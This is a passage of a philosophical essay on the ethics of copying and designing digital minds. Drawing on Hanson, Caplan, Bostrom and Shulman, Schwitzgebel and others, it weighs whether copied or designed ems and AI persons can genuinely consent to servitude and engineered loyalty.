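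Ruth has better evidence than Durham, though. His four earlier Copies all shut themselves down, whereas about 7,500 spurs have handed in their work to her. She could also ask each spur how it feels in its last minute and record the answers.

Hanson says that ems usually have a right to suicide, but that right is little use to a spur that wants more time. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that such minds would be psychologically mature and able to live for a long time, yet would have very short life expectancies unless somebody paid to keep them running. If dying young is a serious loss for someone who could have lived long, these minds might have an especially strong claim to assistance. They also leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. If the spur is Ruth, she loses an hour of memory, much like a dental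 patient who takes a sedative, but if it is a new person, it gives up the rest of a possibly long life to finish an audit.

### Choosing minds and changing them

Hanson's employers select minds, while the archive's engineers edited one. If a choir admits only altos, the audition explains why everyone in the choir sings alto, but not why any particular member has a low voice. Similarly, an employer's preference for devoted people explains why an office is full of devoted ems, but each em is devoted because of how the person it was copied from grew up. The em's loyalty carries over from that person, and nobody has bypassed anyone's capacity to assess it.

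The comparison with a choir is imperfect because a rejected soprano can still sing elsewhere, whereas an em that no employer wants to copy has no copies. Employers therefore have more influence than a choirmaster over who exists, though they have none over what any individual is like.

Repeated selection can come close to editing. Suppose engineers make a thousand copies of an em, each with a different small change, and keep the one that objects least to overtime. They copy that one a thousand times with new changes, and repeat this for fifty rounds. The last em may be devoted in a way that the first would have found degrading, although nobody wrote devotion into it. The engineers could even ask permission before every round. But Suber's machine itself agreed to each change in its desires, whereas after the first round the engineers would be asking a copy they had kept because it objected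 least.

In Hanson's scenario, only limited tweaks are useful, which restricts how far this process could go. If it only selects among human volunteers, they formed their own characters, and the question is what they agreed to.

### Caplan and Hanson on docile workers

In June 2016, Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist and colleague of Hanson's, offered a different picture on Econlib. He noted that Hanson often argues from what humans typically do, but also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of them. Caplan asked why employers would not pick the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve without complaint. In a later Econlib post, he predicted that makers would copy such people and treat the copies as slaves.

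Caplan gave his reasons that July. He argued that neither most people nor the law would see ems as human. Humans would control which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, so they would act out of self-interest. He thinks that, morals and law aside, employers' only self-interested reason not to enslave workers is that they do not know what each worker can do. Copying would remove this ignorance, because an employer could make a few dozen copies of someone, give them life-or-death incentives to excel, and then demand the same performance from all the other copies under threat of torture. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, and says that if they are not, this would be a great outcome for humans.

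In *The Future of Slavery*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson reports that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire. Threats of pain can get more out of people who row galleys or pick cotton, but they work badly for complex jobs, where motivation matters and sabotage is easy. He also did not find that employers or slave owners cared much about docility. Personality research links docility to agreeableness, which helps at work, but more strongly to neuroticism, which does not help.

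Hanson also argued from how the first ems would be made. The first scans destroy the brain, and he expects the people scanned to be well-paid volunteers at the height of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, he argues that either the first people scanned expect decent treatment or somebody kills them against their will.

Hanson's volunteers are unusually well placed to consent. Durham and the archive's original each knew that one mind would carry on as before, and planned from that mind's point of view. A volunteer whose brain the scan destroys has no such assurance, and so has as much reason to ask what an em's life is like as a patient has to ask about an operation. But this applies only to the first em, which can then copy itself at no risk. Hanson also expects later scans to be of promising young children, who could not give informed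 consent to anything so drastic, so their parents would presumably decide for them.

The volunteers' consent also depends on their expectation that they will be free, and Hanson admits that he cannot offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery would stay the same. If the law came to allow slavery, he says, copies of a single productive em could fill a whole slave sector. Each copy would remember volunteering in the expectation of freedom.

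In Caplan's scenario the original's consent hardly matters, and he does not discuss whether the docile people would agree to be scanned. His two methods of control are also hard to reconcile. If employers have to threaten their ems with horrible pain, the ems obey out of fear, not loyalty. If the ems are docile enough to work without threats, their originals' agreement tells us little about what the originals wanted, because such people go along with almost any request.

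Matt Cederholm, a reader of Caplan's July post, asked why employers wouldn't copy people who enjoy servitude, which he thought would remove the moral problem. Another reader, Mark Bahner, replied that slavery is involuntary by definition, so nobody can enjoy it. Bahner's reply addresses only whether the arrangement should be called slavery. The workers Cederholm describes would still be neither afraid nor deceived, and their originals would have consented sincerely.

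An original's eagerness is not enough to establish an em's autonomy if the link between them is too loose. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, an emulation that a company bases on scans of thousands of people who eagerly volunteered. The engineers set many of her parameters to averages across the scanned brains. She starts out barely coherent and can think consistently only after the equivalent of millions of years of processing. The volunteers allowed the company to use their scans, but none of them is her original. She presumably remembers no decision to volunteer, and would have no reason to think of any volunteer's decision as her own.

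### One worker in a thousand

Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that an AI should not be made to work without its consent, but they add that consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult. They say this is a particular problem when somebody has engineered the consent, or when employers' demand for compliant workers leads an unusually compliant individual to copy itself until its copies form "an enormous exploited underclass".

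The archive's added loyalty is close to the first case. The second case requires no editing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a firm offers a thousand ems a thousand jobs that allow no leisure at all. Tom accepts because he likes to be busy and dislikes arguing about terms. The other 999 refuse. If ems could not be copied, the firm would have only one worker and would have to offer everybody, including Tom, something better. Because Tom can be copied, the firm fills all thousand jobs with Toms and never improves the offer. The other 999 have to accept the same terms or look elsewhere.

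Nobody has threatened or deceived Tom, and every worker agrees to the job. But people's consent normally protects them partly because others might refuse. When most workers turn down a bad offer, the employer has to change it, and copying removes this pressure.

The Toms' compliance may still be their own. If Tom came to like hard work through an ordinary life with time to think about it, his copies have the same claim to that liking as the archive's copy has to its love of the archive. Their situation could still be unfair even if their loyalty is autonomous. Agreement among a thousand Toms is also no better evidence than the agreement of one, because if Tom is wrong about how he will feel after twenty years without a holiday, all of them are wrong.

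Hanson argues that low wages would make slavery unprofitable, since an owner would gain almost nothing from an em that earns barely more than its running costs. Low wages also weaken the consent of free ems. A Tom who wants to leave can look for another job at much the same pay, or cut his costs by running more slowly, which Hanson mentions as a way for ems to grow poorer without losing their freedom.

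Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that related instances of an AI may share rights and responsibilities, just as people today must answer for what they did when they were younger. Their examples are intellectual property and reputation. If one Tom bungles an audit, clients may reasonably think less of the others. This fits the earlier finding that copies can inherit guilt, but neither is a reason to think that one instance's permission is also the others'. Shared rights might help the Toms if they bargained as a group, as Hanson expects copies of the same person to do, but because every member would be as compliant as the original, the group would probably accept the first offer.

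Bostrom and Shulman object only to some ways of designing an AI's motivations. They want digital minds to approve of their own creation, but they do not think such approval would excuse making a mind whose life was probably going to be wretched, so in their view approval cannot show that a design is good. They also note that the threat of punishment may not deter minds made willing to sacrifice themselves for a group, so the law might have to punish whoever made them.

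### Asking the mind from before the change

People who change their own motives may fail to foresee the drawbacks, Bostrom and Shulman warn, and the new motives may then stop them from changing back. Among their safeguards is a procedure in which earlier saved states of a digital mind approve or veto later changes "after observing their effects". They give it one line, but at the archive it might work like this:

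1. On Monday the engineers save the original's state.
2. They add devotion to the foundation to the copy, and let the copy work for a year.
3. They start the saved state on another machine and show it the year's records, including the recordings the copy deleted. It can also talk to the copy.
4. If the saved state approves, the devotion stays. If it vetoes the change, the engineers remove the devotion.

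The original gave its endorsement before anyone knew what a devoted copy would do. The saved state has the original's values and habits of judgment, but it can see what happened. It also has an advantage over the copy, which has a year's experience of the devotion but judges it while still feeling it, because the saved state has never felt devoted to the foundation and that feeling cannot affect its verdict.

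A mind saved on Monday may still be the wrong reviewer, because it wants what the original wanted on Monday, including the foundation's money. After reading that the copy worked hard and the funding continued, it might approve for the same reasons that made the original's endorsement suspect. A better procedure would wake the copy without the devotion, tell it that it is the copy, and then save its state before the edit, so that the reviewer knows which of the two minds has to live with the result.

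Starting a saved state also creates another mind, and someone has to decide what happens to it after it gives its verdict. If the engineers switch it off, it is in effect a spur. They could also cheat by running it repeatedly with slightly different records until one version of the mind approves, much as Durham re-ran his Copies.

A veto would harm a copy that wants to keep its devotion. The engineers would be altering the copy against its present will because an earlier mind objected, much as clinicians override a patient's present wishes when they follow a self-binding directive. This seems much easier to accept when the veto restores the values the mind had before an edit than it would be if the saved state could also veto changes the copy had made by thinking. Few forty-year-olds would let their twenty-year-old selves decide which of their opinions to keep. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal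 covers only modifications, but in software it may be hard to distinguish an edit from learning.

Reviews of this kind suit cases of engineered consent, but they would do little for Tom, because nobody changed him. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time, so there would be plenty of earlier Toms to ask. But they all like to be busy, dislike arguing about terms, and see the job as he does.

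### Copiers and parents

Children do not agree to be born, and their parents' choices shape what they come to care about. A couple might raise their daughter on a farm hoping she will take it over, and at thirty she might love the place. Her parents' decision helps explain why she loves it, but that does not make the decision hers. If her love of the farm is her own, it is because she had years in which she could have come to hate it.

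In the comments on Overcoming Bias, one defender of copying argues that a copier's consent is stronger than a parent's, since the copy is nearly identical to someone who agreed moments earlier and we know pretty well what it would want. The same reader thinks copying a mature mind imposes less on it than childhood does, because a child spends years depending on others. An opponent answers that the original agreed to be copied but not to become a copy, and could relax on a luxurious island while the copy does work that the original would never accept for itself.

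Because Ruth shares her memories with her spurs, she can predict what they will tolerate far better than any couple can predict what a baby will want at thirty. But a good prediction that somebody will agree is not agreement. Parents have an excuse for deciding alone, since they can't ask a baby. An original that does not ask has less excuse, because a copy can answer as soon as it wakes. The defender could reply that asking is pointless when everybody knows the answer, which may be true of Ruth's 7,501st spur but was not true of the first.

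The copy has another advantage over a designed servant because it remembers growing up. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, recalls an argument he made with Mara Garza. They argued that a human being can reasonably choose to wash dishes for a living, or to die for others in battle, because she has had a long childhood in which to explore her values and perhaps reject those of her parents. An AI person, on their view, should have a similar period before it commits to such a life. If the original's history belongs to the copy, it supports the values that the original explored while growing up, but not a devotion that engineers added later.

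One of the readers points out that society makes parents look after their children or hand them over to someone who will, whereas nothing in Hanson's scenario obliges an em to look after its copies. Schwitzgebel thinks wise parents hope their children will become independent enough to act against their parents' interests when that is best overall. An original that insists on loyal copies hopes they won't become that independent.

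Schwitzgebel describes parents who have a child only on the condition that they will give it a happy life until it is nine and then kill it painlessly, so they can spend their money on something else. The child might prefer this life to none, but the parents plainly act wrongly. If a spur is a new person, Ruth's position is uncomfortably like theirs. Her best defence is that she would not mind being the spur. The same claim would not excuse the parents at all, but it is a better defence for Ruth because the spur shares her attitude to ending and will not discover that it has been deceived.

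### Willingness by design

In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen defends making robots that want to serve human ends, against the view that this would be a new form of slavery. As Schwitzgebel reports the argument, if a person can reflect on her life and conclude that she likes washing dishes, a designer might make an AI that does the same. The AI's reasons would be as good as hers, and it would enjoy the work as much.

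Schwitzgebel replies with the example of Klara, the robot narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), whose makers designed her to be devoted to a child named Josie. Klara is as intelligent as a person, and nothing could make her happier than doing her best for Josie. Schwitzgebel thinks her makers committed an atrocity, though a pleasant one, because they made a person who could not properly value herself as anyone's equal. He holds that an AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression. If he is right, Klara's approval of her life cannot justify what her makers did, because they designed her to approve of it.

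Designed approval may still have some worth. It could be sincere, and interfering with Klara's life for her own good would be hard to justify to her. But we usually count someone's approval in favour of an arrangement because she might have withheld it, and Klara's makers ensured that she would not. Internalists can answer that she endorses her devotion wholeheartedly, and that everyone else's life has been shaped by causes too. Yet a manufacturer can easily design a mind to pass their test. Shulman and Bostrom, discussing welfare, observe that designers could probably give a digital mind whatever second-order endorsement a theory required.

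Bales suggests that an outside influence on a mind's desires is illegitimate, and so impairs its autonomy, when it shows disrespect for that mind as an agent. Physical laws and genes cannot show disrespect, so they do not impair autonomy in this way. He also doubts that being designed is enough to impair autonomy, provided that the designer had the creature's flourishing in mind and left it real freedom to decide how to pursue it. On his view, autonomy is impaired when a mind has its desires because they serve its creator's interests.

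If the copy is a new person, Bales's suggestion counts against the archive's added loyalty, because the original had that loyalty written in to secure funding. If the copy is the same person, the original used only itself. In either case, the copy is in a better position than the servants Bales mainly discusses, who want only to serve. It still has its love of languages, its honesty and its patience, and Bales allows that a mind with a wider range of desires could serve to some extent without losing its autonomy.

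It is harder to say how autonomous Tom's copies are. Tom liked hard work before he had heard of the firm, so the firm's interests don't explain why his copies like it. But the copies exist because that suits the firm, and Bales also says that being a servant "as the core of why you exist" plausibly impairs autonomy. If so, the thousandth Tom is less autonomous than the first, though their minds are exactly alike. Bales could accept this, because he thinks autonomy depends partly on people's relationships to one another. It seems more natural to say that the firm has treated the thousandth Tom with less respect, and that his liking for work is as much his own as the first Tom's.

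Pruss (2026) makes two arguments that also lead to different conclusions about Tom. The first is that people make artefacts to serve their own purposes, so making a person as an artefact treats that person as a mere means, even if the maker's purpose is for the person to live freely. By this argument, the firm would be acting wrongly. The second is that whoever designs a digital person fixes its basic purposes and so controls somebody else. Nobody designed Tom's purposes, so this argument does not apply to his copies, though it does apply to the archive's engineers.

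Schwitzgebel gives a real example of willing service that he considers entirely self-respecting. Cam has cleaned up after students in the cafeteria at the University of California, Riverside, since he graduated there in the 1980s. He likes playing a small part in university life, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Schwitzgebel says that a robot with a life like this would quit if conditions turned bad. The same should be true of copies of Cam, because they would share his reasons for staying and his readiness to leave. An employer who wanted a workforce that never left would have to copy someone more like Tom, or remove the copies' readiness to leave.
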